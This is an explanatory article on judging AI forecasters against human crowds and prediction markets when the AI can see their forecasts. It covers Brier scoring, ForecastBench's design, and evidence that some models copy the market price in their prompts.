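# Comparing AI and human forecasters when the AI can see human forecasts

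## What is being compared: forecasts, crowds and markets

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by weighing evidence rather than fitting a statistical model to past data. People do it in tournaments, on public forecasting platforms and in prediction markets, and researchers now put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models have caught up quickly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935),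 though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

It is hard to compare AI and human forecasters when the AI can see the human forecasts. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70%, and an AI system searching the web for news finds the market and answers 70%. If the ceasefire happens, the AI earns the same good score as the market. It would have earned that score too if it had reached 70% from news reports without seeing the market, so the score can't show whether the AI made any judgment of its own. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) called this piggybacking on human forecasts and warned that it can make a claim to "match human performance" circular. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's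 GPT-4.5 and the market forecasts in its prompt on ForecastBench, a leading public benchmark of AI forecasting.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

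Because the error is squared, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. For a belief p and a report f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

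The leftover term, p(1 − p), remains however honestly a forecaster reports, and it varies widely between questions. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but improves the score on coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which looks clearly better. A Brier score therefore means little unless we know which questions it covers, and comparing a human score from one set of questions with an AI score from another is risky.

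ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as one minus the square root of the Brier score, times 100%. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, and always answering 50% gives 50%. The post described the index as strictly proper, but a reader objected that on a single question it is one minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, accepted the correction. The ranking does not change, because everyone's average Brier score is converted in the same way.

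Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which they gave about 30% happen, and likewise at every other level. Someone can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on each one's chance of becoming pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one success in five is 20% rather than 10%, but it is more useful. It also gets a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

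### Why an average beats its typical member

Benchmarks usually use human forecasts in the form of crowd forecasts, which combine many people's answers into a single probability. Averaging gives crowd forecasts an advantage that doesn't come from any individual's skill. If three people forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that then happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.117. Their average forecast, 0.7, scores better, at 0.09. The difference, 0.027, equals the variance of the three forecasts.

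For any set of forecasts and either outcome, the Brier score of a group's average forecast equals the members' mean Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. A variance cannot be negative, so the average never does worse than its members do on average. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), derives it by writing each person's error as the average's error plus that person's distance from the average. When both sides are squared and averaged over the group, the cross term disappears because the distances sum to zero. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that a version of the result also holds for other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score.

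*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the guarantee covers only the comparison with the mean individual error. In the example, the person who answered 0.9 easily beat the average. Adding weak members can also make a good average worse. Wilson found that, measured head to head against the professionals, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The gain also depends on disagreement, which tends to shrink once people see each other's answers. If the same three forecasters compare notes and move to 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, their average is still 0.70 and still scores 0.09, but the mean of their individual scores drops from 0.117 to about 0.090. The typical member now looks much more accurate, although the group's forecast has not improved. An AI that reads the crowd's forecasts before answering can improve its own score in the same way. The group's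 forecast can also get worse if people follow one another toward a wrong number. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research in which exposure to other people's predictions reduced the diversity of opinion and made the aggregate less accurate. It therefore matters whether a forecast is independent, meaning that the forecaster made it without seeing anyone else's forecast of the same question.

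### Market prices and superforecasters

A prediction market combines a crowd's forecasts through trading. Its basic contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader with news that makes the event look less likely sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when no one expects enough profit to make another trade worthwhile. More confident traders can stake more money, so a market gives weight to confidence, unlike a simple average. According to studies cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), markets often match or beat polls on identical questions.

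Reading the price as a probability is still an approximation. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that when traders disagree, the price need not equal their average belief. Suppose every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. A price of 0.70 then balances the market if 70% of traders believe the chance is above 0.70 and 30% believe it is below. Their average belief could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91. The gap between price and average belief is probably smaller in real markets, given how well their prices score as forecasts.

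The accuracy of a market price depends on when it is taken. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared two prices, taken ten days apart, for each of 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions. The Brier score improved from 0.0843 for the earlier price to 0.0767 for the later one. (Both scores are low partly because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.) A closing price would do better still, since traders keep responding to news until the question resolves. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares language models with the market platform Manifold, treats the closing price as an upper bound on what the human crowd could achieve and adds a fairer baseline, the last price before each model's training data ended.

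The other common benchmark is the superforecaster, a person selected for being among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The label doesn't imply any particular method or profession. Reports that an AI has matched "superforecasters" nearly always refer to a group's combined forecast, which benefits from averaging and is harder to match than a typical superforecaster's own forecast.

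### Three abilities behind one score

A ForecastBench question from September 2025, originally from Metaculus, asked whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the country before January 1, 2026. An AI could do well on it by finding information, such as the current case count and how fast it was growing, or by judging from that information how likely cases were to surge within three months. It could also look up the Metaculus community prediction, the platform's combined forecast, and reuse the judgment of people who had already worked on the question. Most good answers probably combine all three, and the Brier score doesn't measure how much each contributed.

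An AI that finds the right market and reads it correctly saves work for someone who wants a decent probability and has no time to research the question, so reusing human forecasts is sensible. A good score earned this way is evidence that the AI can relay a good forecast when one exists. But it gives little reason to trust the AI on a question nobody has forecast, such as whether a particular company's supplier will deliver on time, and a relayed forecast offers nothing to a user who can already see the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) therefore measures a forecast's absolute quality separately from its advantage over the market's consensus, which it measures by the return from betting at market prices.

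People often confuse this problem with leakage, which is access to information from after the forecast date. Leakage mostly affects backtests, in which researchers ask a model questions that have already resolved and try to restrict it to information available on the forecast date. This restriction can fail. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with a cutoff of September 2024, they got a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Even the choice of questions can give answers away. For example, a model that knows it is answering a resolved question in 2025 can infer that Queen Elizabeth did not live to 100, because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

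A crowd forecast from before the forecast date is not leakage, because it was public and any human forecaster could have looked at it. Asking only about future events prevents leakage of the outcome, but the AI can still find the crowd's forecasts, perhaps more easily, since the markets are open while it searches. A crowd forecast does count as leakage when a backtested system finds a market price from after its supposed forecast date.

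### How ForecastBench is built

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a self-renewing test of the same name, made up only of questions about the future. Since its relaunch in October 2025, the test has had a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks.

Half of the questions, 250, are market questions, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" They come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus combines forecasts and has no trading, so it isn't strictly a market, but all four sources supply a crowd's probability for each question. The other 250 are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data. Examples include whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over a given month than the recent average, and whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given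 date. The two halves count equally toward the overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates, while market questions more often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. Every market question also comes with a human forecast that an AI could copy.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the schedule of a round in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The organisers draw the questions ten days before forecasts are due and record the market price of each market question at that time. This is the shown price, which the benchmark calls the freeze value. The organisers publish the questions at midnight UTC on the due date, and teams have until the end of that day to submit. By then the shown price is ten days old, and a system with web access can look up a newer one.

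Entries appear on two main leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models answer without tools or a market forecast. On the Tournament leaderboard, models receive the shown price, and teams may add anything else, including web search, extra training and a scaffold (the program that runs a model's searches, repeats its forecasts and averages them). A high Tournament rank is therefore evidence about a whole system that has seen the crowd's forecast. The Baseline leaderboard comes closer to isolating a model's own judgment, though its models also lack current news. The institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

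The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer questions from a set of 200. Each member of the public answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey, for an average of 49 answers per question. The superforecasters had nine days. They each started with 20 questions and worked alone. About halfway through, they entered a group stage, where they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasoning and answer more questions. Each question received at least three superforecaster answers, and eight on average. The benchmark scores each group's median forecast. For market questions, the survey pages also showed participants the market price given to the models, so neither group's median consists of independent forecasts. In the original results, the superforecaster median had a Brier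 score of 0.096, the public median 0.121 and the best language model 0.122.

No current model has answered the questions that ForecastBench's superforecasters answered, so the benchmark compares them using scores adjusted for difficulty. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) bases its headline claim on this adjustment and on human forecasts that were then two years old. The institute cautioned that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

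## How human forecasts reach an AI's answer

ForecastBench gives models a market price directly, but an AI can pick up human forecasts in other ways. A web search may turn up a prediction market, or a news story that quotes its odds. Some developers add a step that compares the AI's draft forecast with the market. Others use crowd forecasts to tune the AI beforehand, which can shape its answers even if it never sees a price.

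### A price in the prompt

An odd ranking led to the discovery of the best-documented case of copying. In ForecastBench's October 2025 results, GPT-4.5 led all language models on market questions, including several released after it came out in February. Bastani and colleagues compared its forecasts with the market prices in its prompt. GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions (21%), and its median deviation from the price was 0.5 percentage points. Several other models also copied the market price.

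The exact matches and the small median deviation are better evidence of copying than the correlation of 0.994. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A forecaster who always answered halfway between the market price and 50%, giving 70% for a price of 90% and 30% for a price of 10%, would correlate perfectly with the market. A wide spread of prices also raises the correlation. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a forecaster whose answers scatter around them with a standard deviation of 4 points has a correlation of about 0.994. That forecaster's median gap from the market would be nearly 3 points, several times GPT-4.5's.

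Bastani and colleagues noted that a model could do better by looking up the current market price than by copying the one in its prompt. They also expected more capable models to start finding relevant markets without being told to. Leaving the price out of the prompt would then no longer keep it from the model.

### Market odds in search results

An AI with web access can find a prediction market without looking for one. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a very simple entry from the AI company xAI. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search, a search tool for the social network X and a way to run Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. This set-up has no step for consulting markets, but ForecastBench draws its market questions from public platforms, so a search for a question's wording could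 return the market page.

Human forecasts can also reach an AI indirectly, through news summaries. Metaculus runs its own bots on a standard prompt with places for the question, its background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. The prompt has no place for a crowd forecast, and Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Even so, the news summary could include a report that traders give a bill a 30% chance of passing, or that "analysts widely expect" it to fail, which is a crowd forecast without a number. Evidence and other people's forecasts are hard to separate because news reports contain both.

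In a survey after its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus (2026) found that bots using more research providers tended to score higher (r = 0.42, with 39 respondents). More providers bring in more facts but also more quoted odds, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the two made the research useful.

The clearest example of an AI relying on prices it found itself comes from a Financial Times test, which Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* summarised in July 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The newspaper's Monetary Policy Radar service had already compared superforecasters with futures markets on US Federal Reserve decisions. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* reports that the superforecasters did better from 2023 into 2025. The new test added an AI forecasting system and backtested it on rate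 decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls on its knowledge cutoff to prevent leakage.

The AI did as well as the market, and its own explanations suggest that this was because it used market prices. For the Fed's April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had depended heavily on trackers of market prices. Its explanation from a week before the September 2025 decision named two anchors for its forecast, Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities for each possible rate decision. The Financial Times concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Leakage controls let such prices through, and blocking prediction markets would not have kept them all out, since FedWatch gets its probabilities from ordinary financial futures.

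Good Judgment draws a stronger conclusion, that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist a market overreaction. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung sharply towards an end to rate rises while superforecasters barely moved, and were right. The AI's backtest began more than a year later, so nobody knows what it would have forecast. An AI can read a tracker and still discount it. Before the September 2025 meeting, the AI put the chance of a rate cut below 90% for a time while the market was in the low 90s, so it was not simply repeating the market's number.

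The superforecasters' advantage at that meeting is also weak evidence of better judgment. They kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, and the cut came, so their Brier score was a perfect 0. A market at 92% would have scored 0.0064. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%, and one meeting isn't enough to tell whether it was. The longer record since 2023 is better evidence.

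### Checking a draft against the market

Cassi, a company whose systems have ranked near the top of ForecastBench, deliberately built a market comparison into its pipeline. As Bastani and colleagues described it in January 2026, the system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current pages and filters them for relevance and recency. An ensemble of models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that run) then makes forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast. If the question came from a prediction platform, the system then compares its forecast with the market price, a step Cassi calls crowd adjustment. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it.

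Cassi entered the system both with and without the crowd adjustment, and the version with it scored better by nearly 0.01 Brier points. That is more than half of the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems at the time. The adjustment applies only to market questions, which make up half of the overall score. If the 0.01 refers to the overall score, as the other figures in the post do, the improvement on market questions alone was nearly 0.02.

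Reviewing only the drafts that differ most from the market can capture most of the benefit of reviewing them all, because the Brier score squares errors. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the market forecasts 70%. Compared with the market's forecast, a draft of 65% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0025, while a draft of 40% raises it by 0.09, or 36 times as much.

However, large disagreements are also where an AI would show that it knew something the market didn't. If the true chance is 40% and the review moves a 40% forecast to 60%, it worsens the system's expected score by 0.04. Cassi's gain suggests that when its drafts were far from the market, the error was usually in the draft.

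In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a newer Cassi system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute described the architecture as broadly similar, with refinements to how the system gathers, organises and combines information. Its summary lists the search and ensemble stages but not the crowd adjustment, so it is unclear whether the newer system still uses that step. Good Judgment complained that it "remains entirely unexplored" whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices. For Cassi that is a little too strong, since the January comparison measured the effect of one deliberate use of the price, though not what Cassi's searches may have found before the draft.

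### Crowd forecasts as a training target

A developer can also use human forecasts as the standard for a good answer, which is faster than waiting for outcomes. An answer about next year's election can't be scored against the result until next year, but the crowd's forecast is available today.

Metaculus's *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (June 2025) describes a search by Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, for prompts that would make language models forecast better. His program started with Metaculus's standard prompt, generated 25 alternatives, and tested each on 112 open questions. It then changed and recombined the five best to make another 25, and continued until it had tested 100 prompts. It ran the top few on 230 new questions. The models got recent news about each question but not the community prediction.

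The community prediction came in at the scoring stage, where Wilson treated it as the true probability. If c is the community prediction and p is the bot's forecast, the bot's expected score is

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. For any community forecast c, the bot's score is highest when its own forecast p equals c. Suppose the community is at 70%. A bot that also answers 70% scores about 12, while a bot that answers 90% scores about −10, which is worse than answering 50%. If the event then happens, the ordinary version of the score, which uses the outcome, reverses the ranking and gives about 85 for 90% and about 49 for 70%. Wilson acknowledged that the method penalises a bot for predicting better than the community.

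On the test questions, the best tuned prompt raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 15.02 to 21.53. The maximum was 38.8, which a bot could reach only by matching the community prediction on every question. But DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the prompts tuned for it than with the standard one.

GPT-4.1's result was also different on live questions. In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the tuned prompt averaged +2.76 points per question and the standard prompt +4.71, over 351 to 354 questions. Metaculus lists several possible reasons but has not tested any of them. Some community predictions may have been out of date, and the questions used for tuning may not have resembled those in the tournament. The program also judged each prompt on a single forecast, while the live bots averaged several. A more general reason is that the best bots are now nearly as accurate as the community prediction,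 so they have less to gain from imitating it.

The live result supports only limited conclusions. Metaculus also found that, among prize-winning bots, those whose makers evaluated them against the community prediction tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.32, p = 0.08) and did not appear when it compared winners with non-winners. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot labelled "optimized-prompt" came seventh among 65 Metaculus bots, ahead of bots running several newer models, while no GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt made the top twelve. These rankings point in the opposite direction, although the top twelve bots' confidence intervals all overlapped.

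Unlike a bot that reads a market price, a bot tuned this way gets no crowd forecast for the question it is answering and has to work out its own answer. It has learned general forecasting habits from the crowd, such as how much weight to put on the status quo. Hiding market prices during a test would not remove that influence, but there is less reason to remove it, because the habits also apply to questions that no crowd has forecast.

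The alternative is to score forecasts on what happened. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) evaluates a trained forecasting agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. An agent that disagrees with the crowd and is right therefore gets full credit. Scoring on outcomes doesn't discourage copying, though. If an agent's search tools return market prices during training, relying on those prices will usually earn a good score, because they are accurate.

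### Why a close match does not prove copying

Bastani and colleagues knew that the market price was in GPT-4.5's prompt. More often, outsiders have only a list of forecasts that closely resemble market prices. Dominus examined 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts and found that 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, including 9 above 0.99. Among the top 30 entries, an anonymous one called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble market prices. The teams behind these entries haven't published what their prompts contained, and outsiders can't tell from the forecasts alone how a system arrived at them.

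Two forecasters who read the same evidence well should agree. Suppose the question is whether a legislature will pass its budget by the deadline, and it has done so in 14 of the last 20 years. A trader looks up the record, finds nothing unusual about this year and buys until the price reaches 70%. An AI finds the same record, reasons the same way and answers 70%. A second AI skips the research and copies the price, so its forecast is identical to the other two. As AI systems and markets get more accurate, more of their forecasts will match.

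A match between an AI's forecast and the market price is stronger evidence of copying when an independent forecaster would be less likely to give the same answer. In an invented example, an AI that copies the market lands within half a point of the price 90% of the time. On a question priced at 1%, such as whether an obscure candidate will win a presidential election, a competent independent forecaster might land that close 50% of the time, because nearly everyone who knows the subject will answer about 1%. On a question priced at 43%, the independent forecaster might do so only 5% of the time. If copying and independence are equally likely at the start, one match raises the probability of copying to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, on the 1% question and to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 95%, on the 43% question. This difference matters for ForecastBench because many of its prices are close to 0 or 100%.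 Some of red-lizard's 67% must come from questions on which almost any good forecaster would match the market. The share of matches on questions priced between, say, 20% and 80% would be more useful.

Questions on which the price has moved are even more useful. Suppose a market stood at 70% when ForecastBench recorded the price shown in the prompt, and bad news lowered it to 55% by the due date ten days later. An AI that answers 70% has probably copied the price in its prompt, unless its news was also ten days old. An answer of 55% is harder to interpret, because the AI may have looked up the current price, or it may have read the bad news and reached the same conclusion as the traders.

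A forecast can also depend heavily on the market price without being close to it. If an AI's own estimate is 40% and it averages this with a market price of 70%, it will answer 55%. A search for near matches would miss this answer because it is 15 points from the price, even though the price had half the weight in the average. So a low rate of matches doesn't establish independence from the market either.

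### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest way to start checking whether an AI saw human forecasts is to read its search logs. A complete log records every query and the full text of every page returned, including any odds quoted in a news story. If neither the log nor the prompt contains a human forecast on the question, the AI could have copied one only from its training data. If the log does contain one, the AI had access to it but may not have used it.

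A forecaster's stated reasons can show that it used a human forecast as well as had access to it. The Financial Times's AI named FedWatch and Polymarket as anchors, which is good evidence that prices influenced its answer. Similarly, Dominus quotes one of ForecastBench's superforecasters, who had also been shown the market price, as writing "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If an explanation doesn't mention a price, that is weaker evidence that the price had no influence, because people and models can leave out things that affected their answers.

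The most direct evidence comes from giving the same system the same question twice, once with a market price of 70% and once with a price of 40%, while keeping everything else fixed. If the answer is the same both times, the price had no effect. If the answers are 70% and 40%, the system is copying the price. If they are 66% and 42%, a 30-point change in the price moved the forecast by 24 points, so the price has a weight of 24/30, or 0.8. If the system is taking a weighted average, its own estimate has the remaining weight of 0.2. The price contributed 0.8 × 70 = 56 points of the 66% answer, and the system's own estimate contributed the other 10, so that estimate is 10/0.2, or 50%.

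Language models give slightly different answers each time, so the experiment needs many runs and many questions. The weight a system gives the price may also vary with the size of the disagreement, as it would in Cassi's pipeline, where the review starts only when the gap is large, so it is better to test several altered prices than one. A system with web access may look up the real price and notice the discrepancy, so the researcher has to control its search results too. The experiment measures how much a system relies on the price, not whether it should. A high weight may be justified, because market prices are accurate and a sensible forecaster who sees one should usually move towards it.

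Hiding the price is simpler and doesn't require misleading the system. How much the forecasts change shows how much the system needed the price, and the forecasts made without it show how well the system does on its own. Researchers can also check whether the AI's forecasts contain information that the price doesn't. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the market alone, which couldn't have happened if the system had only copied the price.

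ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without showing them the market price. It has no such comparison for outside teams' entries, including the anonymous ones whose forecasts most closely resemble market prices.

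## What seeing the market price does to a score

ForecastBench has tested models with and without the market price since it began. It gives a model the same questions and instructions twice, once with the market price in the prompt and once without, and compares the two Brier scores. Using the same questions matters because some are much harder than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty. In a paired comparison, a question's difficulty affects both forecasts, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

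### The same model, with and without the price

In the benchmark's first results, from 2024, Karger and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions when it saw the market price and 0.133 when it didn't. On dataset questions it scored 0.138 in both cases, so the price accounted for the whole difference between its overall scores of 0.122 and 0.136. Giving it recent news articles as well as the price didn't help, and it scored 0.112 on market questions. Eight of the top ten entries were language models, and seven of those had the price.

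Those results cover only 76 market questions. For questions that had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast, which favours copying the crowd. If the crowd was at 70% when the model answered and is still at 70% at scoring time, a copied forecast gets a perfect score of 0, even if the crowd later turns out to be wrong.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) avoids this problem by using only resolved questions from the same round. Vaticinus, a company that develops forecasting systems, compared 46 pairs of entries from 17 models. The entries in each pair differed only in whether the prompt contained the price. All 17 models had better Brier scores with the price, by a median of 0.033, and their forecasts moved a median of 7.7 percentage points closer to it. But none of the round's 130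 language-model entries was as accurate as the price itself, which had a Brier score of 0.069. The best entry, OpenAI's GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100.

Dominus published a larger comparison in August 2026, with 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs of ForecastBench's own baseline models. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs. The median gain was 15.66 points on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. (These medians differ by slightly more than 15.66 because the run with the median gain need not be the run with the median score.)

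An index of 51.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235, and 68.1 to about 0.102. The Brier gain is about 0.13, four times the 0.033 that Vaticinus found for the July 2024 round. The two analyses cover different models and rounds, and neither explains why the gains differ. One possible reason is that the baseline models have no web access, so they have no information about events after their training data end. The older those data are when a round takes place, the more a model can gain from recent information, and the price may be the only recent information it gets.

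Suppose a bill was popular when a model's training data ended but failed in committee last week. The model might put its chance of passing at 40%, while the market price is 2%. When the bill fails, the model's own forecast scores 0.16 and the copied price scores 0.0004. Most of that gain comes from the news about the committee, which the model could have got from a newspaper. Dominus's 15.66 points therefore combine the value of the crowd's judgment with the value of recent news.

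Seeing the market price still improves scores substantially when the AI can look up news for itself. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) backtested two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash) on 265 resolved Polymarket questions. The models could make up to three web searches and read pages, but filters blocked prediction-market sites and removed material published after the forecast date. Withholding the market price worsened their Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075. With the price, the systems in the study scored 0.186 to 0.215, and none reliably beat the price itself, which scored 0.189.

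Without the price, the best of the four models, Opus 4.5, scored 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because the study excluded any with a price below 10% or above 90%. The filters also sometimes rejected pages that the models tried to read. Newer models might do better, but these results make it hard to treat a model's score with the price as a guide to its score without it.

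Seeing the market price can also change which model scores better. Afifi and colleagues trained a model much smaller than Opus 4.5 to do its own research, and it narrowly beat Opus when neither saw the price (0.254 against 0.256). Seeing the price improved the small model's score by about 0.04 and Opus's by at least 0.055. If both had seen it, the small model would have scored about 0.214 and Opus 0.201 or better.

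### Working out the copying score

Whether 68.1 is a good score depends on what the market price would score on its own. Dominus calculated this for market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, using ForecastBench's public scoring code.

For each question, the program takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the due-date price, which is the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the due-date price was 70%, a forecaster answered 80% and the event happened. The forecaster's score is 0.04, the price's score is 0.09, and the difference is −0.05. A negative difference means the forecaster did better than the price. The adjusted score, A, is the average difference over all of a forecaster's resolved questions.

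A forecaster who exactly matches the market has an adjusted score of 0, which doesn't look like a Brier score. The program therefore adds a constant, C, which is the average Brier score of the due-date price over the whole pool of resolved market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The sum A + C is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, an estimate of what the forecaster would have scored on a typical set of questions. The last step converts it to the Brier Index:

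Index = (1 − √(A + C)) × 100

A forecaster who submits the due-date price on every question has an A of 0, so the difficulty-adjusted Brier score is 0.0769. Its square root is 0.2774, and the index is 72.26.

The shown price is about ten days older, and its Brier score was worse by 0.0076 in Dominus's comparison of the two prices. Submitting the shown price unchanged therefore gives A = 0.0076 and a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.0845. The square root of that is 0.2907, which gives an index of 70.93. Dominus calls this copying score the "copier line".

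The same formula gives the published results for superforecasters and for Cassi, the highest-ranked AI system in the comparison. The adjusted scores for the baseline models in the table below come from running the formula backwards from Dominus's medians.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score (A) | A + C | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | +0.158 | 0.235 | 51.5 |
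| Baseline models with the price (median) | +0.025 | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, submitted unchanged | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.26 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

The baseline models scored much higher when they saw the market price, but they would have scored nearly 3 points higher still by submitting it unchanged, because their changes made it less accurate on average. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points above what copying the price would have scored, and Cassi scored 5.7 points above it, so copying can't explain either result.

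Of the 273 entries in August, 204 scored no better than the copying score of 70.93, and 239 scored no better than the 72.26 that the due-date price would have earned. The 35 entries between the two figures are hard to interpret, because a system with web access could have beaten the price in the prompt by looking up a newer one and copying it. Dominus writes that copying can't reach 72.26 because no participant saw the due-date price. That holds for a model that has only its prompt, but a model with web access could open the market's page on the due date. For a system that searches the web, 72.26 is the better benchmark, and Cassi beat it by 4.3 points.

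Dominus writes under a pseudonym, so this account of the scoring is worth checking. Bastani and colleagues, who run ForecastBench, confirm that they use the market's Brier score to measure the difficulty of market questions. The rest of the formula reproduces the published figures. With the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173, it gives an index of 75.58, and the leaderboard showed 75.6. Dominus also worked backwards from the leaderboard and got a C of 0.0768, while averaging the difficulty figures that the organisers publish every day gave 0.0769.

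The Baseline leaderboard, where models answer without tools or prices, adjusts scores differently. Its statistical model, two-way fixed effects, treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general accuracy and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the forecasters' results. A question on which all the models did badly counts as hard, regardless of its market price. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the due-date price is the right reference for Tournament systems, which can use tools, but that baseline models are at a disadvantage against it. The copying score therefore has no direct equivalent on the Baseline leaderboard.

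Scores need some adjustment for difficulty because superforecasters and current AI systems have answered different questions. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's methodology, the institute tested several scoring methods in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true ability. Rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

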